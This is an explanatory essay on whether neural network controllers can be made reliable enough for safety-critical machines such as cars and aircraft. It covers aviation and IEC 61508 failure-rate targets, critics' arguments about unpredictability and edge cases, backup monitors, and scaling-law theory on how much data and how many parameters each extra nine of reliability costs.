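# Can neural network controllers be made reliable enough for safety-critical control?

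## Neural network controllers and the failure rates they must meet

A neural network controller is a trained neural network whose output controls a physical machine. The network is a mathematical function that passes a list of input numbers through several layers, each of which multiplies them by adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Training on examples sets these weights, or parameters, so engineers don't have to write the rules by hand. Such networks fly drones, move robot hands and drive cars. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego et al., 2025) describes work on two networks at the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, one that regulates a cooling tower and another that steers a particle beam.

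Engineers disagree about whether to trust neural network controllers where a failure can kill people. Much of the disagreement is about failure rates, because safety standards set the tolerable rate for the worst failures as low as one per billion hours.

### Controller, plant and loop

Take a car that must stay in its lane on a motorway. Control engineers call the machine or process under control the plant, so here the plant is the car on its road. The controller is whatever decides the steering angle. It takes in readings, such as a camera image or the distance from the middle of the lane, and puts out a new command many times a second. Fink and colleagues write the arrangement as three equations, one step of time after another:

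xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, t)

yₜ = h(xₜ, t)

uₜ = κ(rₜ, yₜ, t)

Here x is the state of the plant (the car's position, heading and speed), y is what the sensors measure, r is the value to aim for (the middle of the lane) and u is the steering command. The function f represents the physics of the car, h its sensors and κ the controller. A neural network controller is a network used as κ. Networks can also be used as f, as learned models of a plant, but those networks don't output control commands.

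The equations form a closed loop, in which the controller and plant run together and each action changes the controller's next input. In an open-loop test, the network runs alone on recorded or given inputs. An engineer might feed it ten thousand camera images from a human's drive and compare its steering angles with the driver's, but the network's steering errors would not change the next image.

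Controllers with the same open-loop error can perform very differently on the road. Suppose the network errs by a constant 0.1 degrees at the front wheels, which would look negligible on recorded images. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), in a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, that error carries the car 0.85 metres sideways in 1.7 seconds if nothing corrects it, roughly the gap between a car and its lane line. If the controller instead counter-steers by about 0.6 degrees for each metre of drift, and damps the swing in heading, the car settles some 17 centimetres off centre. The two cases differ only in how the network responds to off-centre images, which are rare in recordings of good driving.

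Fink and colleagues distinguish two kinds of requirement. Static properties concern the network alone and require that every input in a given set produce an output in another given set. Temporal properties, such as staying in the lane, concern the control loop and require that the state remain in the safe set at every moment.

### Written rules and trained weights

A conventional lane keeper might use a single line of algebra: steering angle = −k₁d − k₂θ, where d is the car's distance from the middle of the lane, θ is the angle between the car and the lane, and the engineer picks the positive numbers k₁ and k₂. For small angles, d changes at the rate vθ and θ at the rate v/L times the steering angle, with v the speed and L the distance between the axles. Put together, these give

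d″ + (vk₂/L)d′ + (v²k₁/L)d = 0,

which is the equation of a damped spring. Any positive k₁ and k₂ make the offset die away, and the engineer can prove it on paper before the car moves. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, works through a proof of the same kind for an oven, whose distance from the desired temperature can only shrink.

Conventional controllers differ in how much work the engineer must do. The most common type, the PID controller, reacts to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. It needs careful tuning but no model of the plant. A linear-quadratic regulator computes the optimal feedback for a plant with linear equations and a quadratic objective. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to predict the plant's behaviour over a short period, solves an optimisation problem under constraints such as "never cross the line",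 applies the result and then repeats the process.

Any guarantee these methods provide holds for the real machine only as far as the model fits it. El Mabsout points out that many complex systems have no usable model, and that PID controllers fail completely on some plants. The lane keeper must also recover the d in its formula from camera pixels. Writing rules to do this in glare, in rain or on worn markings is much harder than writing the steering law, and that difficulty is a large part of why networks are appealing for driving.

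The most direct way to train a neural network controller is imitation. To train a network to steer a car, for example, engineers record people driving, pair each camera image with the driver's steering angle, and adjust the weights to reduce the average difference between the network's angle and the driver's. This doesn't require a model of the car. But rare scenes have little effect on the average, and good drivers seldom leave the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back to it.

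In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function, perhaps a point for each second near the middle of the lane and a large penalty for crossing a line, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward. Most of this happens in simulation because, as El Mabsout explains, the algorithms need a great deal of experience, and it is unsafe for them to explore on a real machine. The simulator's physics never quite match the real car's, so a network that drives well in simulation may fail on the road. Researchers call this the sim-to-real gap. Reward functions are also hard to write, and two training runs with the same reward function can produce different behaviour.

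The third method copies a slower conventional controller. MPC, for example, may solve its optimisation problem too slowly to control a moving car. Engineers can run it in advance on many states, store the answers and train a network to reproduce them quickly. The cooling-tower network at CERN is of this type. This method helps safety work because an engineer can compare the network with the original controller at any state. However, the network also inherits any errors in the original controller's model.

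### Edge cases, operating domains and nines

An edge case is a rare situation that requires a response the controller would not learn from common situations. Roadworks where temporary yellow lines cut across the old white ones are an edge case, because a network that has learned to follow white lines will steer into the barrier. An empty motorway under a strangely coloured sky is also rare, but it is not an edge case because the usual steering works there.

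The number of edge cases a controller meets depends on its operating domain, the stated conditions in which people may use it. The lane keeper's domain might be divided motorways in daylight, without snow, below 80 miles per hour. A close counterpart in aviation is the operating envelope in the flight manual. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), manufacturers must show that essential equipment works throughout this envelope, including any changes that emergency procedures make to it, and in outside conditions such as turbulence, lightning and rain. A failure rate means little unless its domain is stated. Narrowing the domain is often the easiest way to lower the rate, but something must then detect when the car is about to leave it.

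Each additional nine of reliability cuts the failure rate tenfold, as from 99.9% to 99.99% success. A failure probability p corresponds to −log₁₀(p) nines. The count is meaningless without a unit, such as per command or per hour. A lane keeper that issues ten commands a second issues 36,000 an hour, so a network that gets 99.99% of its commands right still gets an average of 3.6 wrong every hour. Most of these errors do no harm because the next command corrects them, so nobody can convert accuracy per command into crashes per hour without running the controller in closed loop.

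### What counts as reliable enough

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that its average probability is on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ per hour for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about 10⁻⁵ for those that only reduce safety margins significantly.

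The FAA traces the one-in-a-billion figure to rough estimates made in the 1960s. Britain's aviation authority, while writing the rules for Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, and concluded that such causes together should produce less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. To avoid adding up every hazard, it then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness repeats this division to explain the rate that European regulators plan to apply to electric air taxis over cities.

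The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to each failure condition, not to a whole aircraft, and the FAA adds that it is not a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the figure is not enough, because no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable. A calculated 10⁻⁹ also does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A network with sole command of an airliner's controls would conflict with the single-failure rule whatever its error rate.

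Industry outside aviation relies on IEC 61508, an international standard that grades electronic safety systems at four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts continuously, such as a lane keeper, the top level covers rates from 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that 10⁻⁹ is the lowest rate anyone may claim, however good the design. The aviation figure, by contrast, is a requirement. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies. Voting on its replacement, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the new text clarifies how artificial intelligence falls within the standard's scope. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the publication date.

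For cars, the usual benchmark is the record of human drivers. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from the US road safety agency, 16,750 people died on American roads from January to June 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. The rate tends to be lower in the first half of a year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.05 for the first six months and 1.10 for the whole year. The count includes pedestrians and anyone else who dies within 30 days of a crash. The national rate also averages over very different conditions. In the first quarter of 2026, the estimated rate was 1.60 in Mississippi and 0.47 in Minnesota.

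Comparing the road figure with the others requires converting it from a rate per mile to a rate per hour. The agency's estimates do not include an average speed, so the table uses an assumed average of 30 miles per hour. At 60 miles per hour, the hourly rate would double, a difference of about a third of a nine.

| Yardstick | What it counts | Rate per hour | Hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, one failure condition | Catastrophic failures from one cause | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion |
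| Civil aviation, whole aircraft (Concorde reasoning) | Catastrophic failures from all system causes | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million |
| IEC 61508, top level, continuous use | Dangerous failures of one safety function | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 100 million to 1 billion |
| US roads, January–June 2026 | Deaths from every cause | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 million |

The table's aviation target is 300 times stricter than its road figure, mostly because the target covers one cause of failure in an aircraft while the road figure covers every cause of death. For whole vehicles the factor is about three, but the units still differ because the aviation figure counts accidents, each of which can kill hundreds of people, and the road figure counts deaths. The road figure also includes deaths involving drunk and speeding drivers, so a controller that only matched it would drive less safely than a sober, careful person.

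The choice of failure-rate standard still makes a large difference once every car has a controller. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, or 110 billion hours at 30 miles per hour, and 36,640 people died in traffic crashes. Over the same driving, a fatal failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would mean about 11,000 fatal failures a year, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ would mean about 110.

The failure rate that the network itself must meet depends on whether a backup can catch its errors. If an independent backup catches 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, the network can issue such commands 100 times as often as it could without one. A person is a weak backup by this measure. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed industrial plant fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. Without any backup, a lane-keeping controller that issues ten commands a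 second would have to cause no more than one death in about 118 billion commands to match the death rate on American roads.

Critics doubt that neural networks can be made reliable enough for safety-critical control. They argue that a network's behavior in situations unlike its training examples is too unpredictable to rely on where a failure can kill. They also argue that each tenfold cut in the error rate requires much more than ten times the data and parameters.

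## The argument that neural networks are too unpredictable for dangerous machines

The software engineer David Parnas made the argument from unpredictability in "The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence" (*Communications of the ACM*, 2017). He wrote that because computers follow instructions unquestioningly, we must be able to show that their programs will behave correctly in any situation that might arise. In his view, learned programs fall short of this standard because they rely on heuristics, which usually work but have no theory behind them and may fail in unusual situations.

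In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021), a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, similarly concluded from fatal crashes of partly automated cars that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. Carchidi (2026) argues in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* that complex learned models are not guaranteed to perform accurately and consistently, so nobody should trust them unsupervised where a failure would cause harm.

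Put together from these texts and others, the argument runs as follows.

1. Before a computer takes control of a machine that can kill, its makers must be able to show that it will act safely in every situation it may meet.
2. Machines in the open world keep meeting situations that their training data did not cover, and some of these are deadly.
3. In such situations a trained network may give a dangerous command, and nobody can say in advance when it will.
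4. Neither testing the network nor inspecting it can show that it won't.
5. No other part of the machine, and no human supervisor, reliably catches the dangerous command in time.

Conclusion: engineers should not let neural networks control machines whose failure can kill.

Few critics hold every part of this argument. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, makes the fullest case for the second premise, yet he accepts driverless taxis if remote staff support them well enough. Rober (2025), in *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, accepts the "unpredictable nature" of networks and treats it as a reason to develop safety proofs. Critics also use "unpredictable" in at least five senses, and the evidence is different for each. These senses are random output, opacity, oversensitivity to small changes, failure outside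 the training data, and the lack of a written requirement for each part.

### Random output

Cummings writes in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* that neural networks are non-deterministic, so their outputs differ on every run even with the same input. She repeated the claim in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), citing a chatbot that gives a new answer when someone types the same question twice.

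Neural networks do not, in general, give different outputs for the same input. A chatbot's network computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software around it then draws one at random, but engineers can switch the random draw off. A lane-keeping network has no such step unless its designers add one, so the same image produces the same steering angle. Parallel processors can cause small differences because they may add numbers in a varying order, which changes how the last digits are rounded. Engineers can keep the order constant, though this slows the computation somewhat.

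Repeatability helps engineers diagnose failures, because they can replay a failure exactly if they have recorded the network's inputs. But it does not make a controller safe. Carchidi treats a performance guarantee as having two parts, consistency and accuracy, and a network that steers into the same barrier every time is consistent but inaccurate. Randomness doesn't disqualify a component, since hardware also fails at random and the FAA's limits are probabilities.

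### Opacity to human readers

Parnas also wrote in his 2017 column, "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." Boiten, in *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, explains why large networks fail that test. An engineer can write down the exact formula for every artificial neuron and list every connection, yet still have little idea why the network as a whole behaves as it does.

Human drivers are opaque too, and we license them after a short test. Critics answer that people's record justifies that trust. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tries to quantify that record. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, the American road death rate works out at about one fatal decision in 10 billion. The post's example of a very reliable network, a text generator, failed about three times in 100,000, a rate around five orders of magnitude higher.

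Commenters on the post pointed out the flaw in this comparison. The human figure measures closed-loop driving, helped by roads and cars that tolerate some mistakes, while the network's figure is based on single outputs. The estimate shows how reliable a controller must be, but not how far a network driving a car falls short of that.

Another weakness of the comparison with people is that drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas every car in a fleet may run the same network and so share the same fault. Cummings (2024), in *AI Deployment Lessons Learned*, adds that automation replaces human errors in operation with human errors in coding. A single update can spread such an error to thousands of vehicles.

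Engineers can also find out what a network will do without being able to explain its weights. The European Space Agency considers networks black boxes, yet ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) describes a method that bounds a spacecraft's path under a given network, including from starting points between those that engineers have tested. The bounds can serve as a safety certificate. Such methods work best on small networks with a few measured inputs and are much harder to apply to a network that steers from camera images.

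### Large changes in output from small changes in input

The lane keeper's steering law turns the wheels by about 0.6 degrees for each metre of drift, so a one-centimetre error in the car's measured position changes the command by about 0.006 degrees. An engineer can read off the formula how much a sensor error can change the command, but for a trained network somebody has to compute that limit. Some networks are extremely sensitive to small input errors.

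In a 2019 letter published in Communications of the ACM under the heading *A Case Against Mission-Critical Applications of Machine Learning*, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun described their tests of the obstacle detector in Baidu's Apollo self-driving software. The detector uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and each frame of its data normally held more than 100,000 points. Zhou and Sun ran 1,000 tests in which they added ten random points outside the driving area. In 27 of those tests, the software then missed an obstacle on the road. A single added point was enough in 24 of the 27, and a speck in the air could have the same effect.

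These frames came from Apollo's own training data, so unfamiliar scenes did not cause the failures. The failures therefore support a version of the argument that omits the second premise. They don't establish a crash rate, because each test used a single frame in open loop. If every frame carried an independent 2.7% chance of a miss, the detector would miss an obstacle five times in a row in about one of every 70 million five-frame sequences. But successive frames look alike, so one miss makes the next more likely, and only a closed-loop test can measure by how much.

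Ordinary software can change its output just as abruptly. A rule that brakes for anything nearer than 20 metres gives opposite commands at 19.99 and 20.01 metres. Engineers can find that threshold by reading the rule, at least when the program is small. Parnas, replying in the same set of letters, wrote that the danger exists whenever developers don't know exactly what their program will do. He conceded that they rarely know this with today's complex and badly structured systems.

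That concession matters for the first premise, because if makers must show safe behaviour in every possible situation, much of the conventional software already in dangerous machines fails too. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) think it unrealistic to expect anyone ever to verify every part of an autonomous system, which they consider far harder than verifying a modern microprocessor. Critics can reply that bad conventional software is no excuse for bad networks. Cummings's own list of cautionary cases includes the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators grounded over immature control software.

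### Behaviour outside the training data

The argument relies mainly on what Cummings calls brittleness, meaning that an algorithm can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She sorts tasks into four levels of rising uncertainty: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. Keeping a car between clear lane lines is a skill, and she considers it ideal for automation. Recognising a stop sign behind a branch takes knowledge, because the driver must infer the hidden part, and making sense of several conflicting signs takes expertise. In her view, learned systems do well at the lower levels but lack the reasoning needed for the upper ones.

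Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, is more concerned with the training data. His team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently left out both rain and construction zones, where people wear such clothing. More data would probably fix that, but combinations of familiar things are harder to handle. For example, two scenes can both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign but require different responses. A person with a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign may be about to cross, so the car should stop, let them pass and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding up a portable sign, the car must stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round.

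Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A record of a million tickets will probably contain no jackpot, however carefully someone studies it, and a large set of driving data may likewise contain no example of the event that causes a fatal crash. He expects such events to have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each kind of event is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is large. Retraining may also fail. He cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

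*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, another LessWrong post, tries to count the rare cases. It considers a car with 100 subsystems, where any six can interact to cause a new kind of failure, and calculates 100⁶, or a trillion, places for problems to occur. That figure counts each set of six subsystems many times. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets, which is still far too many to fix one by one.

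A commenter replied, correctly, that numerous kinds of failure need not be likely ones. If all 1.2 billion kinds were equally likely, repairing a thousand of them would lower the failure rate by less than one part in a million. If a hundred kinds caused 90% of the failures, repairing those hundred would cut the failure rate tenfold, adding a nine to the reliability. The post's conclusion therefore depends on how the probability is spread across the kinds of failure, which can't be determined by counting combinations. The count also doesn't determine how large the network must be, because a network would need extra parameters for each rare case only if it had to store the cases separately instead of learning a rule that covers many. How fast the required data or parameters then grow is a question about power laws, in which error falls as a fixed power of either.

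Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that any mistake by an automated vehicle, equipment defects aside, is by definition an edge case. Together, these definitions rule out a network failing on a well-covered scene, although Zhou and Sun's experiment looks very much like an example of such a failure. To test the second and third premises, researchers have to decide which situations the training data doesn't cover before they see how the network performs.

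People also meet unfamiliar situations, and Koopman says they "muddle through". He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see, and if he had driven between them he would have dragged the dog along. A car could copy this caution by slowing down whenever a scene is unfamiliar, but it would first have to recognize that the scene is unfamiliar, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in these cases.

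### No written requirement for each part

Dietterich's (2025) lecture slides on machine learning and safety engineering outline how engineers traditionally build a safe system. They define the operating domain, write down the safety requirements, break the requirements and the design into smaller and smaller parts, and check that the finished system meets the requirements. In the lane keeper's formula, k₁ corrects the car's position and k₂ corrects its heading, and an engineer can check each. Nobody assigns a job like that to an individual weight in a neural network. Koopman and Wagner observe in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that a trained system's requirements are only implicit in its training data.

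Boiten concludes that engineers can't test a network part by part, or measure how much of it their tests have covered, because the whole network takes part in every computation. Repairs aren't local either, so retraining the lane keeper on yellow roadworks lines may change how it responds to white ones. Boiten goes too far in calling regression testing (repeating old tests after a change) impossible, because engineers can rerun every old test on the retrained network. But they can't limit the retest to the part they changed, and passing the old tests is little evidence of how the network will handle scenes the tests don't include.

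Engineers can still write requirements for a network as a whole. The static properties that Fink and colleagues describe are requirements of this kind, and a network that copies a slower controller can be compared with the original at any state. Requirements are hardest to write for perception, because no engineer can specify in terms of pixels which images contain a pedestrian.

### Whether the rest of the machine can catch the error

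The last reply is that the network's unpredictability doesn't matter, because people need the whole machine to be safe, and a machine can be safe with an unreliable part inside it. Some of the critics agree. Parnas (2018) allows heuristics where the correctness of the results doesn't depend on the heuristic choices. Boiten accepts networks as components of larger systems that can reliably detect and manage their errors. One design meant to meet both conditions uses a simpler backup controller that takes over near a safety limit.

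A safety monitor works only if it can detect the danger without relying on the network it monitors. An altimeter can show that a drone is too low without using the drone's camera. But a monitor that must detect a child behind a parked car needs its own perception system, probably another trained network, and both networks may fail on the same scene.

The driverless taxi industry has relied on human backups. According to Koopman, this works only if the car's software requests help when it needs it and the remote worker understands the scene, has the time and controls to act, and makes no mistake. Understanding a scene may take tens of seconds, and a car at motorway speed covers 300 metres in ten seconds. Supervision from inside the car has problems too. Cummings calls for human oversight, but her own research has found it to be a weak safeguard. When her group measured the brain activity of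 people driving in a simulator, it dropped on average after about 20 minutes, although they were still doing the driving themselves.

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. Carchidi reports that the number of simultaneous failures appears to have overwhelmed the company's remote staff. Stopping was still a fairly safe fallback, since a stationary car blocks traffic but seldom kills anyone, whereas an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

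### Which premises are open to observation

The first premise is a standard, so no experiment can refute it. The strict version requires safe behaviour in every situation, which would rule out human drivers and much existing software. Under a looser version, makers must show that dangerous failures are rarer than some stated rate. Koopman takes the looser view. He writes that safety was never about catching every edge case, and asks whether companies can catch enough of them to leave a risk that people will accept.

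The other premises are at least partly empirical, and they can be true of one machine and false of another. Evidence against any of them for a cooling tower would weaken the argument as it applies to cooling towers, but not as it applies to robotaxis.

If a fleet drove more and more miles in a fixed operating domain and new kinds of dangerous failure almost stopped appearing, that would be strong evidence against the claim that situations missing from the training data keep arising. The count would restart with each new city or season. The claim about dangerous commands would be weaker if outsiders chose kinds of situation that the training data lacked, such as rain or hand-held stop signs, and the network handled them in closed loop about as safely as familiar ones.

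The fourth premise, that neither testing nor inspection can show a network to be safe, is partly mathematical. A valid proof covering a network, the plant it controls and the whole operating domain would refute the premise for that machine, to the extent that the model of the plant is accurate. Enough failure-free operation to establish the required failure rate would also refute it, provided the network and its surroundings did not change during that time. To refute the fifth premise, engineers could put a deliberately faulty network in control of a real machine, in the situations where it would do the most harm, and count how often the backup fails to prevent an accident.

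## Theory: what rare cases cost in data and parameters

The exponent in the power law relating error to data mainly determines whether critics are right about how much data each additional nine of reliability requires. Theorists have tried to derive this exponent from how often rare situations occur.

### The cost of one nine

Suppose a network's error rate ε falls with the number of training examples D as

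ε = cD^(−α),

where c is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Solving for D gives D = (c/ε)^(1/α), so cutting the error tenfold multiplies the data by 10^(1/α), whatever the starting point. The same formula works for parameters, which have their own exponent.

| Scaling exponent α | Data for one nine | Data for two nines | Data for three nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
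| 0.5 | × 100 | × 10,000 | × 1 million |
| 0.4 | × 316 | × 100,000 | × 32 million |
| 0.1 | × 10¹⁰ | × 10²⁰ | × 10³⁰ |

The critics are therefore claiming that α is well below 1. Reducing the American road death rate of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour to aviation's 10⁻⁹ means adding about two and a half nines of reliability. That would require about 96,000 times as much data if α were 0.5, and nearly 10²⁵ times as much if it were 0.1.

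The data needed grows as a power law in 1/ε and exponentially in the number of nines, so people who use either description are correct. The two are equivalent because k nines means ε = 10^(−k), which turns a fixed power of 1/ε into 10^(k/α).

Many scaling curves also include an error floor, a constant added to the right-hand side of the formula. The figures in the table then apply only to the part of the error above the floor. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, no amount of data would achieve a sixth nine. A camera in thick fog could create such a floor because its images don't contain the information the network needs.

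### A ranked list of cases

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, set out to find the simplest model that produces power laws. Every example belongs to one of a list of distinct cases. The learner memorises the right answer for each case it has seen and makes an error on any case it hasn't. For a car, one case might be a cyclist at dusk and another a road worker with a portable stop sign. If case i has probability pᵢ, the chance that it comes up next and was absent from all D training examples is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^D. Adding this up over all cases gives the expected error:

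ε(D) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^D.

With m equally likely cases, the sum is (1 − 1/m)^D, or about e^(−D/m). Each additional nine then requires adding a fixed number of examples, about 2.3 × m, rather than multiplying the number of examples. If a controller faced 1,000 equally likely cases, the critics would be wrong, because each nine would require only about 2,300 more examples.

The result is very different if the cases have a long tail. Suppose the n-th most common case has a probability proportional to n^−(1+a), with a > 0. This is a Zipf distribution, which word frequencies in a text roughly follow. The smaller a is, the more of the total probability lies in rare cases. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives how many parameters and how much data a network needs for such a distribution. The derivation assumes that the network learns cases from most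 to least common, that each case takes up the same number of parameters, C, and that the network needs T examples of a case to learn it.

1. A network that has learned the n most common cases fails on all the others. Their total probability is the sum of k^−(1+a) over every k above n, up to a constant, and this is roughly proportional to n^(−a).
2. A network with N parameters has room for n = N/C cases, so its error falls as N^(−a).
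3. A training set of D examples contains about Dpₙ examples of case n. The rarest case the network can learn is the one for which Dpₙ = T, so n grows as D^(1/(1+a)). Putting this into the first step, the error falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

Each additional nine of reliability therefore requires 10^(1/a) times the parameters and 10^(1+1/a) times the data. The data multiple is ten times the parameter multiple, so in this model each nine requires more than ten times the data, however thin the tail.

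Take a = 0.5, and suppose that the network needs ten examples of each case.

| Error per scene | Cases learned | Frequency of the rarest one | Training scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 1 in 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 5,900 | 1 in 1.2 million | 12 million |
| 0.1% | 590,000 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 12 billion |

Each additional nine of reliability requires the network to handle 100 times as many cases, and so to have 100 times the parameters. It also requires 1,000 times the data, because the rarest of those cases is 1,000 times less common. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it rises by a factor of 100,000.

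Increasing only the data or only the parameters soon stops helping. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result, in which the error is the total probability of the patterns that the network hasn't yet learned. The scarcest resource, whether parameters, data or training time, determines how rare a pattern the network can learn. Training again on old recordings doesn't replace collecting new ones either. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the model of Michaud and colleagues to language and notes that further passes over the same data create no new rare skills.

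The power law also depends on the list of cases being very long. Hutter applied his model to the first 20,469 words of a book, treating each distinct word as a case. The error followed a power law at first, but with enough data it fell faster because the list of words was finite. A controller with a narrow operating domain might reach that point. The cooling-tower network at CERN, which takes measurements from one machine, is a much better candidate than a network driving a car on public roads.

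### How closely networks follow the model

Michaud and colleagues tested their derivation on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each, a small network had to report whether an odd or even number of ones appeared at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits. Subtask frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with a = 0.4, so some subtasks were much more common than others. Given more data or parameters, the networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one quite suddenly, and the many small drops in error added up to a smooth fall in the average. If driving works this way, a car's average error could improve steadily for years while the car kept failing whenever it encountered a portable stop sign.

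The measured exponents didn't match the theory exactly, and small differences in an exponent matter a great deal. For training steps, the theory gave an exponent of 0.29, which means each additional nine takes about 3,200 times as many steps. The experiment gave about 0.45, which lowers that multiple to about 170. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the model usually underestimates this exponent. It also offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which steps and parameters have equal exponents. If the parameter exponent is 0.5, each additional nine takes 100 times as many steps under the Domino model, compared with 1,000 times under the original model.

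Language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues found that predictions of a given word usually improved gradually with model size, without one clear jump. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that networks learn everything in discrete pieces. Hutter calls his own model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", but believes it captures a true reason for the power laws.

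The theory also doesn't give a value for the exponent *a* in driving. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) notes that models of this type assume a power law in the data without explaining where it comes from. Engineers have to measure the exponent, and until they do, the factors of 100 and 1,000 are only an illustration.

### Why a network may have to memorise single examples

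In a long-tailed dataset, many cases appear only once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that a learner that ignores such cases can make many more errors on new data, even though some of these cases are freak events or recording errors. He counts an example as memorised if the learner gives the recorded answer after training with it but probably wouldn't after training without it.

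Imagine a case that occurs exactly once among n training examples. Its true frequency may be around 1/n, in which case it will probably come up again in the next few n scenes. Or it may be a freak that will practically never recur. One sighting can't distinguish the two, so a learner that skips single examples to avoid the freaks also loses the cases that will return. Feldman's theorem puts a price on this:

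error ≥ best achievable error + f × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong).

Here f is the average true frequency of a case that has appeared once in the data. If p is the unknown frequency of a case and E an average over its possible values, then

f = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)].

Feldman calculated this for 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible cases, with each case's frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17% of the examples appear only once, and f is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common answers and the learner can only guess on the examples that appear once, it gets 90% of them wrong, which makes its error about 7 percentage points higher than the best achievable error of about 15%.

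The theorem has limits. If hardly any cases have a frequency near 1/n, ignoring single examples adds almost no error, even when there are many of them. Memorising is also unnecessary where the learner can work out the answer from its other examples. A lane keeper doesn't need to memorise each bend if it has learned a steering rule that works on all of them.

Where the theorem does apply, it implies two problems for controllers. First, engineers often compress a network so that it runs fast enough on a vehicle's computer, and compression limits how much the network can memorise. Feldman uses his result to explain why compression reduces accuracy more on under-represented groups, and the same should hold for rare road scenes. Second, the theorem extends to data with some wrong answers, as long as each recorded answer is still the most likely to be right. So if the only recording of a rare scene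 shows a driver doing the wrong thing, even the best learner will copy the mistake.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on standard image collections. Removing the memorised examples from the training set significantly lowered a network's accuracy. They also found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking images where leaving one out of training made the network much less accurate on the other. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that language tasks provide further support but that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. None of this work involved a network controlling a machine.

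### Cases that share structure

Hutter's learner can't use what it learned about cyclists at dusk to handle cyclists at dawn. Real networks generalise, which can greatly reduce the data they need to become reliable. Suppose each scene combines two parts drawn from 1,000 equally common ones, which makes a million possible pairs. A learner that memorises pairs needs about 2.3 million more scenes for each extra nine of reliability, while one that can handle any pair once it has seen both parts needs about 1,150.

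But that saving depends on the parts being common. If the parts themselves follow a Zipf distribution with a = 0.5, the network fails whenever either part is one it hasn't learned, and the chance of this is about twice the total probability of the unlearned parts. Doubling the error doesn't change the scaling exponent, so adding one nine of reliability still takes 100 times the parameters and 1,000 times the data.

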